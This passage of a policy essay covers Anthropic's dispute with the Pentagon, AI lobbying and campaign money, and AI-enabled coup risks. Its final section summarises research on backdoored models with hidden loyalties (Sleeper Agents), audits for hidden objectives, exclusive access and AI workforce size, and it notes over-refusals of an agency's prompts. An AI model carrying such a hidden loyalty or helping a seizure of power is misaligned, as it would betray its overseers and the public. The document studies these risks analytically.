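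The ban on contractors was a much greater threat to Anthropic than the loss of its Pentagon work. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply the military, and they also rent computing power to Anthropic and sell its models to businesses. Read literally, Hegseth's order could have cut the company off from most of its chips and many of its customers. Concentration in cloud computing thus made the government more powerful, because officials could threaten a developer through a few companies that also wanted military contracts.

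Within days, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs moved to drop Claude or suspend access to it. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing at least half of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

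Parts of the government still wanted to work with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day the company received formal notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, according to news reports cited by the court, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The broader 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that an excluded company can ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review a decision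 under the 2018 act.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, the ban on contractors and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the government should have let the company respond before punishing it, that Hegseth had no authority to impose the ban on contractors, and that Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition of a risk.

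The government's only written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after the president's order. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, or see what users ask. It can change Claude's behaviour only by supplying a new version, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Michael also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Lin treated this as direct evidence of government retaliation.

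The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial loss to one company against interfering in how the military gets AI during an active conflict. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

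Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found a risk of manipulation because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using old versions forever. The company's intentions didn't matter, because the 2018 act doesn't require a bad motive. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but disagreed with her about why the government acted. It found that the cause was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its advocacy of AI regulation.

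Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that verbs such as "sabotage" in the 2018 act point to deliberate deception, while Anthropic had openly stated and enforced its limits. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The majority's reasoning seems to apply to other AI developers as well as Anthropic. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true of every frontier model, and every developer shapes how its next version behaves. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors. The best reply is that the designation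 covers only systems used by the Pentagon and its contractors, and that any buyer may turn down a supplier whose terms it dislikes, although most buyers can't also label that supplier a threat to national security.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse thinks it will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

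For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic is no longer in force. Even if Anthropic won completely, it wouldn't regain its military work, since Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier.

### Seven months to replace Claude

In early March the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by the start of September. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved off Anthropic and that Maven, the military's targeting system, had switched "months ago" (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre (2026), *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*).

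Replacing Claude took a little over seven months, about a month longer than planned, because it was built into several different systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The Navy estimated that moving its ship-readiness system off Microsoft's cloud would take about five times as long as replacing Claude did. A model seems to be much easier to replace than the platform an agency has built its software on.

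OpenAI, xAI and Google took over the work. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, so his account is weak evidence of the models' quality. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. One official told Vincent that he or she could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features GenAI.mil lacked, such as the ability to build agents, rather than to its models.

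Trade associations for contractors told the California court that their members had lost contracts and might have to redesign products that used Claude. There is no public estimate of the total cost of the change, and no public evidence that it caused any military operation to fail.

The Pentagon was well placed to replace Claude because Anthropic had offered to help with the transition and the versions already installed kept working. Anthropic could apply pressure only by withholding future versions. This matters little while competitors match each new model within weeks, but a developer with a year's lead could have set the military's progress back a year by refusing to supply them. The Pentagon therefore succeeded partly because of competition between developers.

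Anthropic survived and kept expanding its computing power. The government could replace the company, but the powers it chose to use have not made Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms.

### What rival companies accepted

Toh and Mullins say the Pentagon's agreements with other developers appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. OpenAI says it kept limits on the same two subjects on which Anthropic wouldn't yield, but redactions in OpenAI's contract make it hard to tell how strong those limits are.

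Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, traces the Pentagon's request for fewer refusals to a clause on "minimal refusal rates" in contract amendment P00003. OpenAI says it rejected that clause in a draft. But Biddle's news outlet had requested only final documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate document shows that both sides agreed to a version of P00003 on 6 February. A government lawyer confirmed that the text with the clause was the signed contract, then withdrew that confirmation hours later. The records show that the Pentagon wanted the clause but don't establish whether OpenAI accepted it.

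A military can have good reasons to want fewer refusals. A model that won't discuss diseases or explosives is of limited use to people whose job is to deal with them. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts until the company helped fix the problem.

But a model's refusals may also be the only limit that works without the customer's cooperation. Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in the contract, and the company couldn't see whether the military obeyed them. Its monitoring software for government users recorded risk scores, but Anthropic had no access to them. If an officer had used Claude for something the contract forbade, Anthropic would have found out only through a leak. A model trained to refuse such requests would at least have hindered the officer at the time,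 though users can sometimes get around refusals by rephrasing.

A company's published limits therefore do little to constrain a government. They do even less if the contract forbids only what is already illegal. An agency that can legally buy people's location records could then use a model to analyse them without breaking the contract. A company that tried to enforce its limits in court would also have to consider what happened to Anthropic. The limits would be more credible if the relevant clauses were published and an independent inspector reviewed how the military uses the models.

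### China's more direct control

The Chinese government has more direct control over what its AI companies build. Rules from 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and forbid content that threatens national unity or government authority. According to *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe. They must also prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

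Although China requires models to refuse more requests from citizens and the Pentagon wanted a model that refused fewer requests from soldiers, both changes make a model more obedient to the state. Ball and Hackemann also describe growing pressure from the Trump administration on companies to align their models with its agenda, for example on diversity. American companies can fight such pressure in court, as Anthropic did.

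China can also gain control with a much smaller stake. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and got one of its three board seats, whereas the US government owns about 10% of Intel and has no board seat. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Within days, they stopped the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant, which would have been the largest in history. No court ruled on whether they had done so to punish him for the speech.

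On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would require licences to deploy restricted models abroad but would not cover foreigners who use them through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

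The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry says most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The exemption reflects a practical limit, since even a very powerful state can't recall a model people around the world have downloaded. It also suggests that China values the foreign users its open-weight models attract. But the controls would let officials decide case by case which companies may take their best unpublished work abroad, and so give those companies another reason to stay on good terms with the government.

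### Who overrules whom

Anthropic, the best-placed AI supplier on classified networks, refused the Pentagon's terms and within eight months had lost that position to its competitors. The claim that companies now have power over the state fits this dispute poorly, but it fits better where the supplier owns the platform. Palantir kept Maven throughout, and the Pentagon never had to find out how long it would take to replace Palantir.

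The evidence better supports the opposite claim, that the state has power over the companies. The US government can block a chip sale worth billions of dollars or acquire part of a company it has just criticised, and the Chinese government can do more. But different parts of the American state can act at odds with each other. A judge blocked the most damaging measures against Anthropic within a month, while some agencies were seeking access to the company's newest model. The president and the defence secretary held most of the power to punish, and the courts only partly restrained them. For premise 4, this means the state can cancel a company's leverage, but its power to do so may escape the checks that the premise is about.

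The interests of governments and AI companies may also be merging, so that neither side dominates. A government that receives 25% of Nvidia's revenue from certain sales gains from approving more of them. If it owns a tenth of Intel, a decision that raises the company's value by $10 billion raises the value of the government's shares by about $1 billion. Developers that accept the Pentagon's terms gain the business of a competitor that didn't. Voters and customers cannot easily object to such arrangements because the important clauses are often secret.

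However, when the government punished Anthropic, four technology trade associations filed a brief supporting the company in the D.C. Circuit, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity. Companies whose interests had fully merged with the government's would probably have stayed silent about a competitor's punishment. The trade associations had selfish reasons, since their members could be punished next, but their interests still conflicted with the government's. A merger of interests is more plausible for particular deals, such as the sharing of Nvidia's export revenue, than for the industry as a whole.

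## Lobbying, campaign money and access to officials

AI companies have good reason to care who governs and what the law says, because governments can punish them. They and their investors can hire lobbyists, pay for election advertising, recruit former officials and draft laws themselves. Their spending is fairly easy to count, but premise 3 depends on what they get for it, which is much harder to measure.

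### How economic and political power can reinforce each other

*Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) warns of a "Medici vicious circle", named after the family that came to rule Florence, in which a firm uses money to gain political power and then uses that power to make more money. Market power makes a firm better able to influence politicians and gives it more to lose if they turn against it. Zingales's worst example is the East India Company, which received a 15-year trading monopoly in 1600 and kept at least part of it until 1833 through lobbying, bribes and a loan to the Treasury.

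A company can influence officials without spending much money. An official who hopes for a job in industry will be careful not to offend a likely employer, as long as that employer seems certain to survive. Zingales points out that few people would have trusted a job offer from Citigroup at the height of the financial crisis, while JPMorgan's offers were credible. By that reasoning, Google has an advantage over OpenAI, which still makes large losses.

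Large companies spend surprisingly little on lobbying. By Zingales's figures, Google spent $16 million in 2014, or 0.02% of its revenue. For 2025, Meta disclosed about $26 million in federal lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about $3 million each. Zingales suggests that companies may not need to spend more because the public is too disorganised to oppose them. Officials may also give in to a threat that companies never have to carry out, as people do with the Mafia. He therefore wants to judge corporate power by what companies obtain.

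That is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because both high and low spending are then consistent with great power. Someone has to show that officials would have decided differently without the company's influence. Zingales's example of Google does not show this. FTC staff concluded that Google had unlawfully maintained its search monopoly, yet the commissioners unanimously dropped the case. People from Google and associated companies visited the White House 427 times between early 2009 and October 2015. Those visits may have influenced the decision, or the commissioners may have doubted that they would win in court.

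The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a "privileged position" even when it doesn't lobby. Companies decide how much to invest and whom to hire, and a government in a market economy can't order them to invest or hire. If a new rule makes investment less attractive, companies invest less, people lose jobs and voters blame the government, without any company having to make a threat. Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, sees this pattern in the relationship between Elon Musk and the government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla built a factory. The hyperscalers' spending on data centres gives American officials a similar reason to be cautious about new rules.

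Lindblom's argument applies whether or not economic power is concentrated, since a thousand small firms that each cancelled an investment would hurt a government as much as one large firm that did so. The argument supports premise 3 but gives little reason to think that splitting up the largest AI companies would make officials less deferential.

AIER, a free-market research institute, objects that Zingales overlooks the possibility that governments may take control of companies in practice. He does discuss overly strong governments, and he wants a "goldilocks" balance in which the state can enforce property rights without being able to seize whatever it likes. But the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that his loop gives too little attention to the danger of an overly strong state.

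### Whether larger companies lobby more

*Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) is the most careful test of the first half of Zingales's loop. It matches mergers between American listed companies from 1999 to 2017 with records of lobbying and campaign contributions. Because a merged company naturally spends more than either of its parts did, the paper compares its spending with the parts' combined spending before the merger. If two companies each spent $200,000 on lobbying before they merged, only spending above $400,000 counts as an increase.

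One model explains why a merger might increase lobbying. Two competing firms face the demand curve P = A + R − Q, where P is the price, Q is their total output, A is the size of the market and R is the help they get from regulation, such as a tariff on foreign rivals. Each unit costs 1 to make. In the standard solution, the two firms together earn 2(A + R − 1)²/9, while a single merged firm would earn (A + R − 1)²/4. If A is 11 and R rises from 0 to 1, the two firms' combined profit rises by 4.7 and the merged firm's by 5.25. Competition reduces the two firms' gain from regulation, so the merged firm has more reason to lobby for favorable rules.

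Cowgill and colleagues found that the average merger raised lobbying spending by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year (roughly 15% to 35%). It also made a company 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points more likely to set up its first in-house lobbying team, a substantial effect given that only 8% of companies lobbied at all at the start of the period. Once a company had such a team, it lobbied in 87% of the remaining half-years. The effects were larger for big companies and for mergers within one industry, as the theory predicts.

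Companies might merge and lobby for the same reason, such as expecting trouble in Washington. The researchers therefore made a second estimate using economy-wide waves of mergers, which affect some companies more than others for reasons unrelated to their own politics. The results were similar. They also found little sign that companies lobbied more beforehand to get their mergers approved.

The evidence on campaign money is weaker. Contributions rose by about $4,000 to $10,000 per half-year, and in some versions of the analysis the rise could have been due to chance. The data also don't show money that a company sends through a trade association. An earlier study by McCarty and Shahshahani found no strong relationship between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is.

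These results probably apply better to Nvidia, which buys other companies, than to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have grown mainly by raising money from investors. They also cover only how much companies try to influence officials, not whether they succeed. As evidence that lobbying works, Zingales cites a study of banks in which regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against those that lobbied, though these banks may differ from others in ways the study couldn't fully account for.

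### Who paid for the AI campaigns of 2026

Two networks did much of the AI-related political spending in the 2026 US midterm elections. Both consist mainly of *super PACs*, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state AI laws. Public First, which Anthropic helped to fund, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has an arm for each party and an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

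The networks' own fundraising claims are much higher than what their official filings show. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but its Federal Election Commission filing for that period (Leading the Future, 2026) shows receipts of $50.3 million and spending of $11.0 million. By April, it and its affiliates were claiming more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which uses the filings, puts the main committee's receipts at $75.5 million by 31 March. Pledges and gifts to the nonprofit might explain the difference, but outsiders can't verify this.

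| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Raised, by its own account | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
| Raised, from committee filings | $80.8 million | Incomplete, because most of the money went to a nonprofit |

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White, reports that the network has raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million for or against candidates. Four people gave about $75 million of the money raised, or 93%. Andreessen and Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. These donations fit Zingales's observation that companies tend to avoid election campaigns, which offend half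 their customers, and leave them to rich individuals. The network's funding is also far more concentrated than ownership of the world's AI chips.

Public First's money is harder to trace. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the network's bipartisan super PAC raised only about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees. Voters couldn't tell from the filings who else paid for Public First's advertisements.

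Leading the Future's spending is also partly hidden. It sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to an analysis by The Intercept described in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

Chenoweth (2026) reported in August, in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, that AI money also went into state elections, on both sides of the argument. Totals for the whole industry are therefore uncertain. White's tracker puts AI spending on congressional races at $79 million, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

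### What the campaigns achieved

The most expensive fight was over the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. The Intercept puts the total lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

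Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and the RAISE Act remained law. Leading the Future may have helped defeat Bores without gaining a friendlier member of Congress. It probably hoped mainly that other legislators would notice what had happened to him, which is the kind of threat Zingales has in mind.

In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Stan also cites a Fortune count showing that most Republicans backed by either network in close races lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

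A committee can make its record look better by supporting candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. If its money had made no difference and it had won half of the competitive races by luck, it would still have won 83 of 92 races, or 90%.

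The losses are almost as hard to interpret. Leading the Future put half its campaign spending into supporting Republicans, and Democrats won control of Congress, so many of the Republicans it backed in close races would probably have lost however well it spent the money. Measuring the effect of the money would require comparing the candidates it backed with similar ones in similar districts who received none, and there were too few competitive races for that to work well.

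Still, the results probably made the threat less frightening. White argues that much of the crypto committees' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and that their defeats have reduced that leverage. Leading the Future's leverage presumably works the same way. The group had a little over $20 million left after the election, enough to run campaigns like the one against Bores in two other districts.

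### Officials and executives who change places

Meeting officials costs companies much less than funding election campaigns and may achieve more. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump in July 2025 to argue for chip sales to China. Within days, Nvidia said the government would again allow sales of its H20 chip. Huang may have changed Trump's mind, but officials also linked the decision to trade talks in which the United States wanted rare-earth minerals from China. Investors seem to value access. Zingales cites a study that found companies' shares rose by an extra 1% in the two months after their executives visited the White House.

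Some people from the AI industry have joined the government. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI, and Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, came from the data company Scale AI. Some officials have also moved to AI companies, such as Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at President Biden's National Security Council and then joined Anthropic.

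In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. They serve part-time in Detachment 201, a unit that advises the Army on technology. Within two months, the Army signed its large agreement with Palantir, which merged many contracts. There is no public evidence that Sankar's commission influenced the agreement, and one of that size takes a long time to prepare. But the commissions gave current or former executives of Palantir, Meta and OpenAI a view of the Army's plans that most of those companies' competitors lacked.

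The government needs people who understand AI, and most of them work or have worked for AI companies. A ban on hiring them would leave officials more dependent on what lobbyists told them. A bigger worry is what officials expect to earn after they leave government. Zingales gives the example of Robert Rubin, who as Treasury Secretary pressed Democrats to change a law that stood in the way of Citigroup's merger with an insurer. Rubin left the Treasury in July 1999, and Citigroup hired him that October for $15 million a year. A long waiting period before officials may join a company affected by their decisions would address this better than a ban on recruiting from industry.

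Connections also have limits. Anthropic employed former national security officials and still ended up with a supply-chain risk designation.

### Anthropic's draft law

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would have let organisations evaluate AI models without a licence and overridden some state AI laws. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

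The court requirement could make it hard to stop a dangerous model in time, because the developer would have most of the evidence and the danger might not be imminent until it was too late. But Anthropic had a legitimate reason to want a judge involved, since a judge had protected it from the worst of the Pentagon's measures.

The clause on state laws is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's other political spending. Leading the Future, the network that Anthropic was paying Public First to oppose, mainly wants national rules that override state laws. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

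Charities and trade unions also write bills and give them to friendly legislators, so the draft was not improper in itself. A company that writes the first version still gains an advantage, because everyone else has to argue for changes to its text. Critics won the promise of a change within days of seeing the draft, but they saw it only because someone leaked it.

### Laws that passed anyway

The industry's clearest defeat came in Congress. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision, supported by many technology companies and investors, that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Brennan Center (2025) observed that the provision's supporters were already planning another attempt, and that much of the Trump administration's AI plan repeated the industry's talking points. The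 resemblance doesn't prove that lobbyists persuaded anyone, since several of the officials responsible held those views before they took office. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave supporters of a national override some of what Congress had refused them.

State legislatures kept passing AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In July 2026, Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier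 AI* (2026).

These laws show that AI companies can't always block regulation, but they are weaker evidence that the companies lack influence, because lobbying can change a law without stopping it. California's governor vetoed a much stricter bill in 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic later endorsed the milder SB 53. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The final version lowered the maximum to $1 million, which is less than 11 minutes of OpenAI's revenue.

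Local voters have been much harder to win over. Stan reports that they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, finds that opposition to data centres also helped to decide key races for Congress. This fits poorly with Lindblom's theory, which predicts that communities will give way to companies that offer to invest. One reason may be that a data centre employs few people once built, while its neighbours fear higher electricity bills, so a town gives up less by refusing one than by refusing a car factory. A company that loses one vote can also build elsewhere. But if most towns refuse, the companies will have trouble finding enough sites with power, and access to the White House will not fully solve that problem.

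### When advocacy becomes power

AI companies are entitled to argue for the laws they want, and legislators would write worse laws without hearing from them. Zingales similarly argues that if businesses had no voice, unions and other organised interests would have too much influence, and no one would be strong enough to defend property rights against the state.

A useful test is whether an official can turn the company down and face nothing worse than disagreement. A senator who reads Anthropic's draft can easily do so and support the other bill. But a senator who votes against a bill because Leading the Future might spend $8 million on the next primary is not free in this way, even if the network never mentions the possibility. That vote depends on how much money the network has and hardly at all on its arguments. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because opponents can't answer a draft they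 haven't seen, and voters can't discount an advertisement if they don't know who paid for it.

Disagreement between companies limits this kind of power. Public First outspent Leading the Future in the Bores primary only because a major developer wanted the opposite policy. Officials can also learn from one company what another has left out. However, Anthropic and the donors to Leading the Future share many interests, including cheap electricity, fast permits for data centres and generous tax treatment of the chips inside them. There may be no rich company to oppose them on those subjects.

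The industry's influence should be greatest on technical questions that few voters follow and on which the companies agree, so the public fights over AI safety are a poor sample of it. Zingales's favourite example is American copyright terms, which Congress kept extending when Disney's rights to Mickey Mouse were about to expire. A similar favour to AI companies might be one paragraph in a tax bill, which would attract much less attention than a $21 million primary.

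## Whether AI could replace the people that rulers depend on

A company that lobbies needs an official to agree with it, and a president who wants to use the police against the opposition needs officers who will obey. If AI systems could do those officers' work, the president could ignore their objections. AI-risk researchers worry about this more than about any other means of power in premise 3, because people who lost power this way might never get it back.

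### The argument step by step

Tom Davidson of Forethought, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the best-known version of the argument in their report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson also discusses it in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a long interview that starts with how coups work without AI. The argument has four steps:

- Seizing or abusing power has always taken many people's cooperation.
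- AI systems could do the work of the soldiers, officials and analysts who now have to cooperate.
- Those systems would obey whoever controlled them, even where people would refuse.
- Nobody else would be able to stop whoever controlled them.

There is good historical evidence that rulers need other people's cooperation. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, and within three hours 190 lawmakers had got inside and voted to end martial law.

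But people may cooperate unwillingly. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win, so a small group that looks likely to win can bring a large army over to its side. The need for human cooperation is therefore a weaker check on rulers than the argument implies, and replacing people with AI would remove less of a constraint.

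The number of people involved still matters because any of them might talk. Suppose each person who knows of a plot has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000 people and about 60% with 50. Real conspirators influence each other, so these numbers are only illustrative, but it seems that AI could make a plot much safer for its leaders without replacing everyone.

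There is good evidence that AI can do analysts' work, but only weak evidence that it can do soldiers' work. Models can already read an agency's files for far less than analysts would cost. Officials also make judgements and answer for them, and it is less clear how much of that a model could take over. No army can yet hold a city with machines alone, so the claim that AI could replace soldiers is a forecast about robots as well as language models.

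AI systems might or might not obey, depending on how developers train them. The last step in the argument, that nobody could stop whoever controlled these systems, is also a forecast and doesn't describe 2026, when the leading developers match each other's models within weeks.

### Three risk factors

*AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three ways advanced AI could make it easier to seize power. In the simplest, a leader staffs an army or a ministry with AI systems loyal only to that leader. American officers swear an oath to the Constitution and have a duty to disobey clearly illegal orders, whereas an AI system has only the loyalties that someone has given it. A government could create this danger without planning a coup, just by asking for systems that reliably follow the chain of command. Armies want the same from their soldiers, but also expect them to refuse criminal orders.

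Someone at a developer could also give a model a hidden loyalty that would affect its behaviour only after customers had come to rely on it. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this, but experiments suggest a hidden loyalty would be hard to rule out. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere deliberately trained models to misbehave under certain conditions and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour.

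In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic asked four teams to find a hidden objective in a model. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's parameters or training data. An army that rents a model over a network usually lacks that access too.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, in which only a few people can use systems that are far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, weapons research or hacking. This requires no secret change to a model. Developers already use their new models before releasing them, and the danger is greater the longer that period lasts and the fewer people can see what the models are doing.

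Davidson and his co-authors think that heads of state, military officers and the leaders of AI companies could all be in a position to attempt a coup. A president commands an army but has to get AI systems from a supplier, and the supplier's chief executive has no army. Keeping military command separate from control of AI systems therefore gives some protection against a coup, but that protection weakens as the state and its suppliers grow closer.

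The report's proposed remedies include clear rules against using AI to seize power, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the best systems for several independent parties. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that a hidden loyalty in one model would not affect every system.

### How many workers the chips could run

Computing power matters to this argument because it limits how many AI workers anyone can run:

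workers at once = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per worker

One million chips that each produce 1,000 tokens a second could run 20 million AI workers at 50 tokens a second each. The best public figures for a large service come from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In 2025 it disclosed that its models had produced 168 billion tokens in 24 hours on an average of about 1,814 Nvidia H800s, which have the H100's processing power but slower links between chips. That is about 1,070 tokens a second per chip. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, several times faster than most people read.

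The table below combines DeepSeek's figures with Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. It treats one H100-equivalent as one chip and allots each worker 21 tokens a second.

| Case | Chips | Tokens per second per chip | Workers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI's compute | 1,743,000 | 1,070 | 89 million |
| The 40% that a leading developer typically uses to serve customers | 697,000 | 1,070 | 36 million |
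| The same 40%, with a model that needs ten times as much compute | 697,000 | 107 | 3.6 million |
| One server with eight chips | 8 | 1,070 | About 400 |

The third case is probably the most realistic for difficult work, because the best closed models may be much larger than DeepSeek's and agents have to keep long documents in memory. The factor of ten is a guess. Even 3.6 million AI workers would slightly outnumber active-duty US military personnel and federal civilian employees combined. They could also run 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as someone with a 40-hour job.

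However, this calculation counts each stream of text as a worker. It doesn't include ability, and if a model can't do an official's job, running a million copies won't change that. The calculation therefore gives an upper limit on the size of an AI workforce, and only for work done at a computer, which excludes physical jobs such as guarding a building.

Companies with equally capable models can still differ in power, because one may be able to run many more copies. Dylan Patel's estimates imply that by the end of 2026 Anthropic will have at least 25 times the electrical capacity of most leading Chinese developers. With the same model and equally efficient chips, it could run at least 25 times as many copies as each of them. Close competition between models is good evidence against a monopoly, but much weaker evidence against power that comes from running more copies.

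### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower version in which nobody seizes power. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems can't run without people. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century. Governments educate their citizens and give them rights partly because they need productive taxpayers and motivated soldiers. If AI did most of the work, governments would get most of their revenue from taxing AI companies and would lose much of their incentive to do this.

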